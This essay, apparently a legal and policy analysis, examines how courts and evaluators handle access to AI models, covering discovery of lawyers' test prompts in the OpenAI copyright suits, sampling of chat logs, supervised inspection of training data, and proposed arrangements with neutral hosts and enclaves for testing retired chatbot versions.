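Most courts have ruled the other way. Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, had claimed trade secrets in more than ten earlier cases and won every time. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court found no error in denying the defendant TrueAllele's code for either the reliability hearing or questioning the witness at trial. A concurring opinion, quoted by New York Appellate Digest, objected that the prosecutor had not shown validation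 of the program by disinterested people with access to the code. Even in New Jersey, the *Pickett* decision covers new DNA programs whose results the State wants to use as evidence. In a later case, NJSACOP, an association of police chiefs, argued that a defendant did not have the same need for the code of a facial-recognition program that had only helped the police find him.

These are criminal cases, in which a defendant's liberty is at stake and the company that owns the program is not a party. A civil court applying Rule 34 would balance the interests differently, and a company being sued has more reason to want to know what the expert is looking for.

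Cybergenetics also let people try TrueAllele in the cloud without buying it. This answers part of Adams's objection, because an expert can give the program a DNA mixture whose contributors he knows and check the result. He can repeat the test as often as he likes, so nobody needs to watch him to make sure he did it properly. But the company may be able to log every mixture he tries, just as a developer can log the questions people ask a hosted model.

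## Private tests and supervised inspections of AI models in court

When a lawyer questions a hosted chatbot before suing its developer, she sends the developer questions that can reveal her strategy. American judges have had to decide whether the developer can also make her hand over those questions in court proceedings, and on what terms her experts can examine parts of a system that customers never see. Much of the record comes from copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The New York Times filed one in December 2023, and in April 2025 a dozen similar cases were brought together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide without a trial whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful "fair use".

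### Whether lawyers must hand over their prompts

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. An exhibit to their complaint contained prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize the books, and its answers. The authors argued that the summaries were too accurate to come from a model that hadn't been trained on the books. OpenAI asked for the account details of everyone who had run these tests, all of their prompts and results, including those that didn't help the authors' case, and any documents about their method. The authors offered only the full conversations behind the exhibit.

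The dispute went first to Robert Illman, a magistrate judge, who settles arguments over evidence before trial and whose orders a district judge can overturn. On 24 June 2024 he ordered the authors to hand over everything. Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock, in *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking*, give four reasons for his order. First, he thought account settings and failed tests were closer to "bare facts" than to a lawyer's opinions. Second, even if work-product protection covered them, the authors had given it up by putting a large share of their results in the complaint. Third, the failures were relevant to OpenAI's defense, whether or not the authors needed them. Fourth, OpenAI couldn't reproduce the results by questioning ChatGPT itself, because it didn't know the settings or the exact wording of the prompts.

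eDiscovery Today (2024) quotes Illman's view that the authors had exaggerated how much their prompts would reveal about their lawyers' thinking. The district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, disagreed. On 8 August she held that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained the lawyers' opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). Opinions of this kind are the most heavily protected form of work product. A party gives up that protection only if the opinions are themselves at issue in the case and the other side has a compelling need for them, and OpenAI had shown neither. The authors still had to disclose the prompts and answers behind the results in their complaint, as Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) points out.

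Martínez-Olguín's ruling is more convincing for prompts than for settings. A list of 500 prompts in order would show which theory a lawyer tried first, which she dropped and where she now thinks the model is weak. The version of the model she used would tell her opponent very little about her thinking, but nobody can repeat her test without knowing it. The ruling also doesn't resolve Illman's worry about selection, since a complaint could quote the three prompts that worked and omit three thousand that didn't.

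The protection covers work done for a lawsuit. If a newspaper's employees use a chatbot to draft headlines, their prompts are ordinary business records, and the usual test for discovery applies. In September 2025, the magistrate judge handling discovery disputes in the Times's case refused to order the paper to hand over prompts from its employees' everyday use of AI (Wang, 2025).

Neither *Tremblay* ruling stops a developer from looking at its own copy of the prompts. Once OpenAI knows which accounts the testers used, it can search its servers for their conversations, unless it has already deleted them. It could also argue that the testers gave up their protection by typing the prompts into its chatbot, since a party normally loses work-product protection by showing the material to its opponent. But if a court accepted that argument, the protection that Martínez-Olguín recognized would be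 almost worthless, because nobody can test a hosted model without sending it prompts.

### The Times and Exhibit J

The Times claimed in its complaint that OpenAI's models could reproduce its articles almost word for word with "minimal prompting", and attached Exhibit J as evidence. In February 2024 OpenAI responded that the Times had paid someone to hack its products, and that the results had taken "tens of thousands of attempts". The Decoder reports that OpenAI also accused this person of using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times was still withholding the details of the work three months later, so OpenAI probably got its figure from its own records.

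In a May 2024 letter, The New York Times (2024) said a consultant had obtained the results with some of the newspaper's employees working at the direction of its lawyers. It argued that work-product protection still applied because the consultant would not testify and the newspaper would not use Exhibit J to prove infringement at trial. OpenAI cited Illman's order when it requested the prompts. The day after Martínez-Olguín overruled him, the Times told the court hearing its case that the order no longer stood, according to Law360's *New York Times Says Judge Nixed Ruling OpenAI Cites* (2024).

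Wang heard the dispute in September 2024. Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit* describes the argument. OpenAI's lawyer said the number of tries each example had taken mattered because the Times's theory was that readers would leave the paper "in droves". The Times's lawyer replied that the case was about how the average user uses ChatGPT, and that failed attempts could not disprove that OpenAI had copied the articles to train its models. Wang denied OpenAI's request at the hearing.

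OpenAI tried again in March 2026, asking Wang to order the Times to produce the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J and to let OpenAI question the consultant under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). It is unclear whether she has ruled on this second request.

The Times's promise not to rely on the exhibit at trial reduces OpenAI's need for the prompts, but an exhibit can help a lawsuit before trial. When a defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so dramatic examples can help a case survive that stage without anyone checking how the plaintiff got them. By the time the defendant can demand evidence, the plaintiff may have replaced the examples with better evidence.

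### What the failed attempts would reveal

If a model reproduces a certain article on average once in 10,000 tries, a tester who tries once will almost certainly fail to get it. If she tries 30,000 times, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of getting the article at least once. She can print that answer in a complaint, where it would look the same as if the model had reproduced the article on every try.

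How much the failed attempts matter depends on what the tester is trying to prove. If she claims that the model has memorized the article, one long word-for-word answer is strong evidence, provided that her prompt did not contain the text and the model could not look it up online. A model won't produce 500 words of a particular article by luck, so the 29,999 or so failures barely weaken her case. If she claims that people use the chatbot to avoid paying for the newspaper, the failures matter a great deal, because readers won't try 30,000 times to get a free article. The Times therefore had good reason to say that failed attempts couldn't disprove copying, and OpenAI had a reasonable point about lost readers.

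In a lawsuit over a chatbot's dangerous advice, the family that is suing may already have the conversation, so it doesn't need to show that the model could give such advice. Its expert is more likely to ask how often the model did so, because the developer's own tests should have caught a fault that appears once in 20 tries. A fault that appears once in 10,000 tries is easier to miss but can still do serious harm, because if a million people ask similar questions, about 100 of them will get the dangerous answer.

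Choosing the best of many wordings can also mislead. If an expert tries 200 wordings of a question, 20 times each, and each wording really works 1% of the time, three or four will probably succeed at least twice by luck and so appear to work 10% of the time or more. The expert can correct for this by running the chosen wording another 1,000 times and reporting only the new runs. The opponent can then check the result with the chosen wording, the settings and all the new runs, without seeing the 199 rejected wordings. This would protect most of the strategy that concerned Martínez-Olguín while giving the developer much of what Illman thought it needed.

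It would still not show whether ordinary people ever ask the question that way, which can only be learned from records of what they typed.

### Who pays for the queries

Thorough testing of a hosted model can be expensive. In 2024 OpenAI offered the Times $15,000 worth of queries to its models and proposed to charge half price for anything more. The Times estimated that it needed $800,000 worth at retail prices, so it would have had to pay $392,500, half the retail price of the remaining queries.

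The $800,000 estimate seems less excessive given how much the Times had published. Its lawyer told Wang that the case involved more than 10 million works, so the estimate comes to about 8 cents per work. At GPT-4's original prices, that would buy a short prompt and one answer of about 750 words. At that rate, the free $15,000 would have covered fewer than 200,000 works, less than 2% of the total.

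The Times could have estimated how often the models copied its articles by testing a random sample, at a small fraction of the cost of testing them all. But American copyright law lets owners claim set damages for each work infringed, which gives a publisher a reason to test every article. OpenAI reasonably objected to providing unlimited free queries, since a plaintiff who doesn't pay has little reason to stop. The retail price was a poor basis for dividing the bill, though, because it includes whatever profit OpenAI makes on each query, and the side that holds the evidence normally pays to produce it.

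Daily News (2025), which was suing alongside the Times, told the court in a March 2025 letter that the newspapers had inspected OpenAI's commercial models.

### Inspecting the training data

The newspapers also wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used to train its models. They complained that OpenAI would not search its own data for them. They had to search it themselves in a tightly controlled environment that Wang called a "sandbox". After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on the rules in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024), dated 4 October.

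Within weeks, the newspapers said that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased a week's worth of their search results, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had asked for a change to one of the machines, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. Even on this account, OpenAI's engineers could alter the machine that held the newspapers' work, and a routine change was enough to disrupt that work.

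Microsoft made its own agreement with the newspapers, which Wang approved on 20 March 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) covers data used in post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model already trained on a huge collection of text. Microsoft said it hadn't taken part in any other stage, and the newspapers reserved the right to challenge that.

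The newspapers must give five days' notice before an inspection and name each visitor at least five business days before their first visit. Each visitor must sign a confidentiality agreement, show identification, and sign in and out. Microsoft chooses the place and provides the data on a secured laptop in a secure room. It must supply the data as it keeps it in the ordinary course of business, so it can't tidy it for the inspection. The room is normally open from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, but if given notice, Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to keep the data available around the clock so that long automated searches can run.

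The laptop comes with search tools, and the inspectors can ask for other software if they have a licence for it and reasonably need it. They normally have to deliver it seven days ahead, and Microsoft can't unreasonably refuse it. Someone is on site to fix technical problems.

Nobody may bring a telephone, camera or storage drive into the room during the inspection. The inspectors type their notes on a separate computer. They can't copy training data into the notes, but they can record statistics, such as how many matches a search found. At the end of each day they copy the notes onto a drive while Microsoft supervises. They can't encrypt the notes, so the supervisor can check them for training data but could also read what the inspectors think. Under the agreement, the newspapers don't waive work-product protection by saving notes temporarily on the secured computer, but the agreement doesn't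 expressly forbid the supervisor to read them.

Microsoft may watch the inspectors only from outside the room, and only to make sure that they don't record, copy or transmit data without permission. The order in the New Jersey DNA case limited monitoring to the same purpose, but didn't require the observer to stay outside the room. Microsoft must also provide an unmonitored side room nearby, with internet access, where the inspectors can talk freely or consult a colleague.

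Inspectors who want to use some of the data in court save those passages in a special folder. Microsoft then has seven business days to produce copies or object. If it objects, the two sides must discuss the objection within three more business days, and the newspapers can then go to the judge. The requests show Microsoft which passages interest the newspapers, but not every search that led to them.

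Developers also want to control who does the inspecting. OpenAI tried to keep its confidential files from Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist the newspapers had hired as an expert, objecting that he also worked for another AI company, Theodora AI. Wang ruled on 1 April 2025 that he could see the files because OpenAI had not shown that Theodora was a "meaningful competitor", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025).

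### What changes when the expert questions a model

Microsoft's terms were written for people searching stored data. Some would work equally well for experts who question a model, but others would expose the experts' strategy or keep them from collecting evidence.

| Microsoft's term | Effect on an expert who questions a model |
|---|---|
| Five days' notice | Reasonable if the notice fixes the exact version, since the developer could otherwise update the model before the test |
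| Secure room and laptop | Useful for unreleased models or model internals, but unnecessary for a chatbot that any customer can use |
| Approval of software seven days ahead | A program that sends questions automatically may contain all of the questions |
| No copying of data | Unworkable for the model's answers, which are the evidence |
| Unencrypted notes | Riskier, because a file of planned prompts reveals the strategy directly |
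| Monitoring from outside the room | Pointless if the developer's server records everything the expert types |
| Unmonitored side room | Just as useful |

Searches of training data also reveal strategy, but less than test prompts do. A newspaper, for example, will predictably search for its own articles. But a family's expert might test whether a chatbot becomes more willing to discuss suicide after a long and affectionate conversation, or after the user claims to be writing a novel. The developer's lawyers could work out the family's theory from a single page of these prompts.

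The rule that Microsoft may watch only to prevent copying would therefore have to cover server logs as well as observation through the window. Otherwise, the developer's lawyers could stay out of the room and still read the entire test afterward. The clause protecting notes saved on Microsoft's computer is a useful precedent because it lets a party store its work on an opponent's machine without giving up the right to keep it private. A similar clause for prompts and answers would prevent a developer from arguing that the expert had disclosed them by sending them to the model.

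### Evidence from ordinary users' conversations

Records of real conversations avoid some of the problems with Exhibit J, because no lawyer wrote the prompts. They also suit the Times's argument that the case is about how average users behave. But OpenAI holds the records, and they contain the private conversations of people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

In January 2025, the newspapers raised OpenAI's deletion of its output logs with the court. In May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required the company to preserve and set aside logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that these included chats that users had chosen to delete. In October, the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) recorded the two sides' agreement to end the continuing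 duty, with some exceptions.

OpenAI and the newspapers then argued about how many conversations the newspapers could examine. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The court eventually ordered the company to provide 20 million, after OpenAI had tried to remove details that could identify users. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) cited the newspapers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled chats contained relevant answers.

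On that estimate, the 20 million chats would contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant ones, so OpenAI could fairly say that nearly all of the private conversations it had to provide were irrelevant to the case. But in a sample of 100,000 chats, the newspapers could have expected only one to six relevant examples, too few to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles. With 20 million, the sampling error would usually be no more than about 14%, even if only 200 were relevant.

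OpenAI asked to hand over only the relevant conversations from the sample. That would have protected more users, but the newspapers would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find every relevant chat. The newspapers pointed to *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, in which Anthropic had agreed to provide 5 million pairs of prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered, and that the judge had never ruled on whether a company must hand over an unfiltered sample.

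Even a large sample of logs can come from the wrong period. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop its products from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the change could show that the filter worked, but would be of little use for estimating how often users had received copied articles before it.

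The newspapers also doubted that the surviving records were complete. In July 2026 The New York Times (2026) asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million chats, arguing that OpenAI had violated the court's orders and failed to preserve logs. It also asked the court to find that the logs showed substantial and systematic copying of the newspapers' work, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

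The request matters because a low rate of copying in the sample would help OpenAI. If the deleted chats contained more copying than the rest, a sample of any size would understate the rate. The newspapers can't check this because they never had the deleted chats.

### Keeping the old model

The May 2025 order concerned logs, not versions of the models. Logs show what a model did, but they can't show what it would have done if the user had asked something slightly different. An expert needs the version the user talked to in order to find that out. Suppose a family says a chatbot gave its son dangerous advice because he told it he was lonely. The family's expert could test this by repeating the conversation many times with and without that sentence. If the company has since replaced the model, the test shows only how the new one behaves.

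Testing the new model could unfairly hurt the family's case, because the expert will find nothing wrong if the company has fixed the fault. American evidence rules generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, so the family might not be able to use the fix as evidence either.

An update during a lawsuit causes the reverse problem, because the new version may also infringe the plaintiff's rights. In March 2025, Daily News asked Wang to make Microsoft provide evidence about a refreshed version of its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had been withholding documents because they related to the new version. The newspapers wanted its output logs, source code, training data and any models it used, as well as a chance to question the assistant. They also asked for access to Deucalion, another Microsoft model.

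Storing an old model costs little compared with storing billions of conversations. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up roughly one or two terabytes and fit on a single drive. Running the model again costs more because it requires powerful computers and compatible software. The company would also have to keep the filters and standing instructions used at the time.

Silvestri lost his case against General Motors because he failed to preserve evidence. The same duty would presumably apply to a model whose answers are the subject of a lawsuit. But under the 2015 federal rule on lost electronic information, a company that carelessly deleted the model might face a lighter penalty than Silvestri did. Even if the company deleted the model routinely, the judge could still order measures to repair the harm, such as barring the company's experts from relying on tests that the other side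 can no longer repeat.

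## Access and observation rights that could work

An expert who wants to question an old version of a chatbot needs somebody to run it and somebody to keep the record. The developer can do both, with or without sending a person to watch. A neutral host could also do both and seal the record until the parties or a judge opened it. The expert could also run her own copy of the model, if the developer gave her one.

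### Four arrangements compared

| | The developer attends | The developer stays away but keeps logs | A neutral host seals the logs | The evaluator runs her own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in use? | Yes, for example when OpenAI escorted outside researchers in summer 2026 | Yes, for most tests of hosted models | Only in pilots that come close to it | Yes for open-weight models, rarely for private ones |
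| Can the developer check the result? | Yes, if it gets the scoring rules | Yes, if it gets the scoring rules | Yes, once the record is open | Only from what the evaluator kept |
| Can it learn or influence the tests? | Both | It can learn them, and could treat her account differently | Not if the host is independent and the version is fixed | Only through the copy it supplies |
| Who can stop harm? | The person attending | Anyone watching the logs live | The host or a separate monitor | Only the evaluator |
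| Are secrets safe? | The developer's are, but the evaluator's aren't | The developer's are, but the evaluator's aren't | Both sides' are, if the host is secure | The evaluator's are, but the weights could leak |
| What does it cost? | Travel and staff time | Very little | Contracts, servers and the host's fee | Powerful computers and strong security |
| Can a small evaluator use it? | Only for short tests | Yes | Yes, if somebody else pays the host | Only with small models |

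A developer gains little from attending a test of thousands of automated sessions, because its lawyer would see little more than a progress counter. A complete log would let the lawyer read any session later. An escort is more useful when an evaluator works directly on the company's internal systems, because the escort can stop the evaluator before she disrupts something.

The developer's own logs are inexpensive and complete, but relying on them can lead evaluators to run weaker tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Its makers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set, because testing on OpenAI's servers would have exposed their fully private puzzles. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side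 needs information that the other wants to hide, and they found that existing arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

An evaluator with her own copy of the model has the most privacy, but the developer has to trust her records. Few evaluators could run a frontier model even if they received one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator being given unprotected frontier weights to keep test questions secret.

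### How close anyone has come to a neutral host

*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes an option in which a trusted third party hosts the test and receives both the model and the questions. The model's owner and the tester must then both trust the host with their material. The alternative is to run the test in a secure enclave, which keeps the host from seeing the model or the questions.

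Trask and colleagues have tried the enclave on a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing group AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, from a collection belonging to the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested it with its own private prompts. The enclave prevented Google from reading the prompts and the evaluators from copying the weights.

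Either side can launch and pay for the enclave, and the only extra power that side gets is to switch it off. No code runs until both have approved it. If a party wants to hide part of its code, software checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the extra computing at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more of the effort.

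The pilot was not neutral in the ordinary sense, because Google owned the model, the cloud that ran it and the service that verified the enclave. Half of the paper's authors work at Google. AVERI accepted that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Gemini's code, because some of it was proprietary. Still, the pilot is a big advance on a 2024 trial by the British institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the trial's evaluation took under two hours. It used GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of biology questions.

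The pilot also had no one to keep a sealed copy of the record. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the answers, so Google would have to ask AVERI for the transcripts if it doubted the score. This may be acceptable when the score is used as a benchmark but not when it is used in a lawsuit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), written for public funding agencies, proposes an append-only log, in which any later change or deletion is visible. Such a log would let both sides check that the host had not lost or altered a batch.

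A neutral host also creates another place the weights could be stolen from. Hurel and colleagues count stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work ends among the main risks of giving outsiders access, and a host would face all three. An enclave reduces these risks, as does hosting only a retired model for a few weeks. If the weights are still too sensitive to move, the developer can run the model itself with its logging off and send the transcripts to a neutral keeper. A court order not to look at the transcripts would be stronger than a promise in a private contract, because a judge can punish a developer that breaks the order. In the longer term, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would prove which model a test ran on and reveal only the result.

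### Fifty thousand sessions with an old chatbot

Suppose a man with a heart condition sues because a chatbot told him to stop taking a prescribed drug and he then had a stroke. He still has the conversation, but the developer has since replaced that version of the chatbot. His expert wants to find out how often the old version gave such advice.

She asks for 50,000 sessions. If the fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, she should see it about five times, and the chance of missing it completely is under 1%. With only 1,000 sessions, she would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, and the developer could present that result as proof that the chatbot was safe.

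A judge could order terms like these. The package as a whole is only a proposal, but courts, regulators and evaluators already use some of the terms.

| Draft term | Practice or proposal |
|---|---|
| The developer restores the version the man used, with its filters, standing instructions and settings. It gives that version a fixed identifier and keeps it until the case ends. | Partly practice, since OpenAI sells some models under dated names. Bucknall and colleagues propose an identifier that reveals nothing else about the model. |
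| The expert gives ten days' notice of the dates and the number of sessions, but not of her prompts. | Practice for searches of stored data, as in Microsoft's agreement with the newspapers. A proposal for testing a model. |
| A neutral host runs the model and seals a record of every session. The developer keeps no log. | Proposal. EU rules already let the Commission order a developer to switch off logs that could track its testers. |
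| A safety monitor who works for neither side can stop the run. | Proposal. Evaluators and developers currently monitor tests themselves. |
| Before each run, the expert tells the host whether it will count. If she reports a result, she discloses every session of every counted run, including failures and crashes, with her scoring rules. | Partly practice. American experts who testify must disclose the data they considered. |
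| The host tells the developer how many other sessions she ran, but not what was in them. | Proposal. |
| The developer can repeat the test on the same version within 30 days. | Practice for many food samples, a proposal here. |
| The developer pays to restore the model. Each side pays for its own sessions at cost, and they split the fees of the host and the monitor. | Proposal. |
| A referee settles disputes within five days, and either side can ask the judge to overrule the referee. | Practice. Federal judges can appoint a "special master" for this, if no available judge can deal with the matter promptly. |

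The rule about counted runs lets the expert try out wordings in private, as the second *Tremblay* ruling allowed, without letting her pick the batch with the most favorable results afterwards. It works better here than it would with a public chatbot because the old version exists only on the host's machines, so she can't run secret trials elsewhere.

The monitor would have little to do in this case, because the chatbot can only write text and nobody will follow its advice. It would be enough to have a person who can switch off the run and a program that watches for output such as instructions on making weapons. The monitor could tell the developer that it had stopped the run and why, but not what the expert had asked.

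### Why the result depends on the full record

Suppose 12 of the 50,000 sessions end with advice to stop taking the drug. The observed rate is 0.024%, or about one session in 4,200. Another run would probably give a slightly different count. The 95% interval for the long-run average is about 6.2 to 21 failures per 50,000 sessions, or a rate of about 0.012% to 0.042%.

The 12 transcripts alone can't support that figure, because they would look the same whether the expert had run 5,000 sessions or 5 million. The full record might show that she made four counted runs, with 12, 5, 4 and 3 failures. The rate over all 200,000 sessions would then be 0.012%, half of what she reported.

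The record could also help her if it showed that 20,000 of the 50,000 sessions had crashed before the chatbot answered. The 12 failures would then have come from 30,000 conversations, a rate of 0.04%.

The interval also assumes that every session had the same chance of failing. Suppose the expert used 100 different opening messages, 500 times each, and all 12 failures followed the message closest to what the man had typed. The failure rate for that message would be 2.4%, a hundred times the average. Quoting only the average would then mislead the jury in the developer's favor.

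Scoring mistakes are harder to find. Nobody will read 50,000 conversations, so a program will probably have picked out the 12. If the developer's expert persuades the referee that three of them were harmless, the rate falls to 0.018%. To find failures that the program missed, somebody has to search the other 49,988 conversations. If they read 3,000 of those at random and found no failures, the program could still have missed about 50, four times as many as it found. Because a sample can leave that many undetected, each side needs to run its own scoring program on the complete record.

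After disclosure, the developer in this example would have the transcripts, the scoring rules and the exact version tested, which is more than an observer in the room could have written down. This weakens developers' objection that they can't defend themselves against a test they did not see. The developer could also repeat the test with 50,000 sessions of its own. By the usual 95% standard, the two results would clearly disagree only if the developer's run produced three or fewer failures, or 25 or more.

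The objection is stronger before the run. An engineer who knows the old system might notice at once that the host had left out an instruction included in every real conversation. The developer should therefore be able to check the set-up with a few harmless questions of its own before the counted run. Trask and colleagues include a similar step, in which each side can give the other a mock version of its material to practise on.

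### Who could open the sealed record

A court can still order the release of a sealed record. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues cite this case in their paper on embedded assessments. They suggest that evaluators agree to tell the developer about any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

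A federal judge can give stronger protection at the start by ordering, under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that disclosing material in connection with a lawsuit doesn't waive its protection as a lawyer's work product. The order also binds other federal and state courts. It would prevent the developer from arguing that the expert gave up the secrecy of her prompts by sending them to the host.

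The host could also split the key to the record, so that opening it would require the consent of both sides or of the referee. This would protect the record from a thief or a curious employee, but a judge could still order everyone to hand over their parts.

Only deletion fully protects the expert's uncounted sessions, so the host could destroy them when the case ended. It could keep the counted sessions, because another patient harmed by the same version might need them. The developer would probably prefer to delete those too, but the privacy argument for doing so is weak, because they would already have been evidence in a lawsuit and contain no real user's conversations.

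### Who pays

If each session cost ten cents, 50,000 would cost $5,000, and the developer's repeat would cost the same. Restoring an old model and paying for lawyers, the host and the referee would probably cost much more.

Standard terms would reduce this. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates and a single contact person at the company. Their paper on access levels mentions a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and could spare both sides some negotiation. Deeper access can also make a test cheaper, because an expert who can see the probability the model gives each possible next word may need far fewer sessions to measure how often it goes wrong.

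Small developers could not afford all this, but many wouldn't have to. A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model doesn't hold the weights, so the court would have to order the supplier to restore the old version. A small company that trained its own model has probably trained a small one, which a host could run on a rented machine. Federal rules also require judges to consider the parties' resources when deciding how much evidence each must produce, so a judge could drop the neutral host and order the developer to run the old model with logging turned off, while a neutral keeper stored the transcripts. The keeper would need storage and a secure office but no expensive computers.

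The injured man may be no richer than the small developer. A host that had to find new clients for every case would also be tempted to please large developers, who could send it more work. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem with auditors and call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A fund that all large developers paid into could keep a host available and lower the fee for someone who couldn't afford it.

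### How the terms change before release

Suppose an evaluator wants 50,000 sessions with a model that the developer plans to release next month. She would still need the identifier to check whether the developer released the version she tested. But she would probably not get a neutral host with its own copy, since few developers would send their newest weights to anyone. An enclave, or the developer's own servers with logging off, would be more realistic.

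The monitor would matter much more because the evaluator may have a version without safeguards, and a test of an agent with internet access can harm strangers. The monitor would need authority to stop the run at any hour. The evaluator would also have to report a dangerous finding at once instead of saving it for her final report, because the developer might otherwise release the model.

The disclosure rule would be narrower than in a lawsuit. An expert witness can give up her prompts when the case ends, but a safety evaluator wants to use hers on the next model. The evaluator could give the developer half of the prompts that caused failures, so its engineers could work on a repair, and keep the other half, which the engineers would not have seen, to test the repair. The sealed record would let an accredited outsider confirm her figures without showing the developer the remaining prompts.

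The company and the evaluator have no judge to appeal to, so the contract has to name a referee before the test starts. The company's board could hear serious safety concerns, but it shouldn't decide whether the evaluator broke the terms, because it is part of the company.

### How the terms change in a surprise test

A regulator that wants to know what ordinary customers receive can't tell the developer the test dates or ask for a fixed version. It has to use ordinary accounts and test whatever model those accounts receive. EU authorities can already do this with finished products such as chatbots.

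Using a neutral host or switching off the logs would reveal the test to the developer, so the developer's normal logs would keep running. The regulator would keep its own record of each session, including the date and, if the product displays it, the version name. Running 50,000 sessions from one account would attract attention or exceed a usage limit, so the regulator could spread them over 500 accounts, 100 each, or accept a smaller test that could find only common faults. The product's usual safeguards would still apply, so a separate monitor would rarely be necessary unless the product could act on the internet.

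After the test, the developer should get most of what it would get in the lawsuit, including the complete record, the scoring rules and time to repeat the test. The regulator should promptly tell the developer which accounts and dates were involved, so that it can find its own copies. A repeat is possible only if the old version still exists, so a law that allowed surprise tests would also have to require developers to keep each version in working order for some time after replacing it.

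### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

A developer that can't watch a test will want to know who is running it. In a lawsuit, the judge decides whether an expert is qualified, and the other side can challenge the expert. Outside the courts, governments and industry bodies are starting to vet evaluators.

The two California bills on AI auditors became law in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports. Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work or use anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents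 for at least ten years, so they can't promise a developer to delete test records soon after an audit.

The second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary status for organizations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that its developer had an audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Neither law requires developers to accept an audit. An executive order of 18 September asked for advice by 16 November on whether the approved organizations should work inside frontier companies.

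Singapore plans to accredit firms that red-team AI systems. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) said the scheme would start by the third quarter of 2026. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will check a firm's technical skill, finances and capacity, and accreditation will last 12 months. The foundation charges no fee, but it requires a commitment to do business in Singapore and evidence of financial sustainability, which a university laboratory abroad would struggle to provide. It also warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers only run generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system, and that proper testing has to fit the product and its users. An accreditation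 scheme would have to examine a firm's actual tests to see whether they do.

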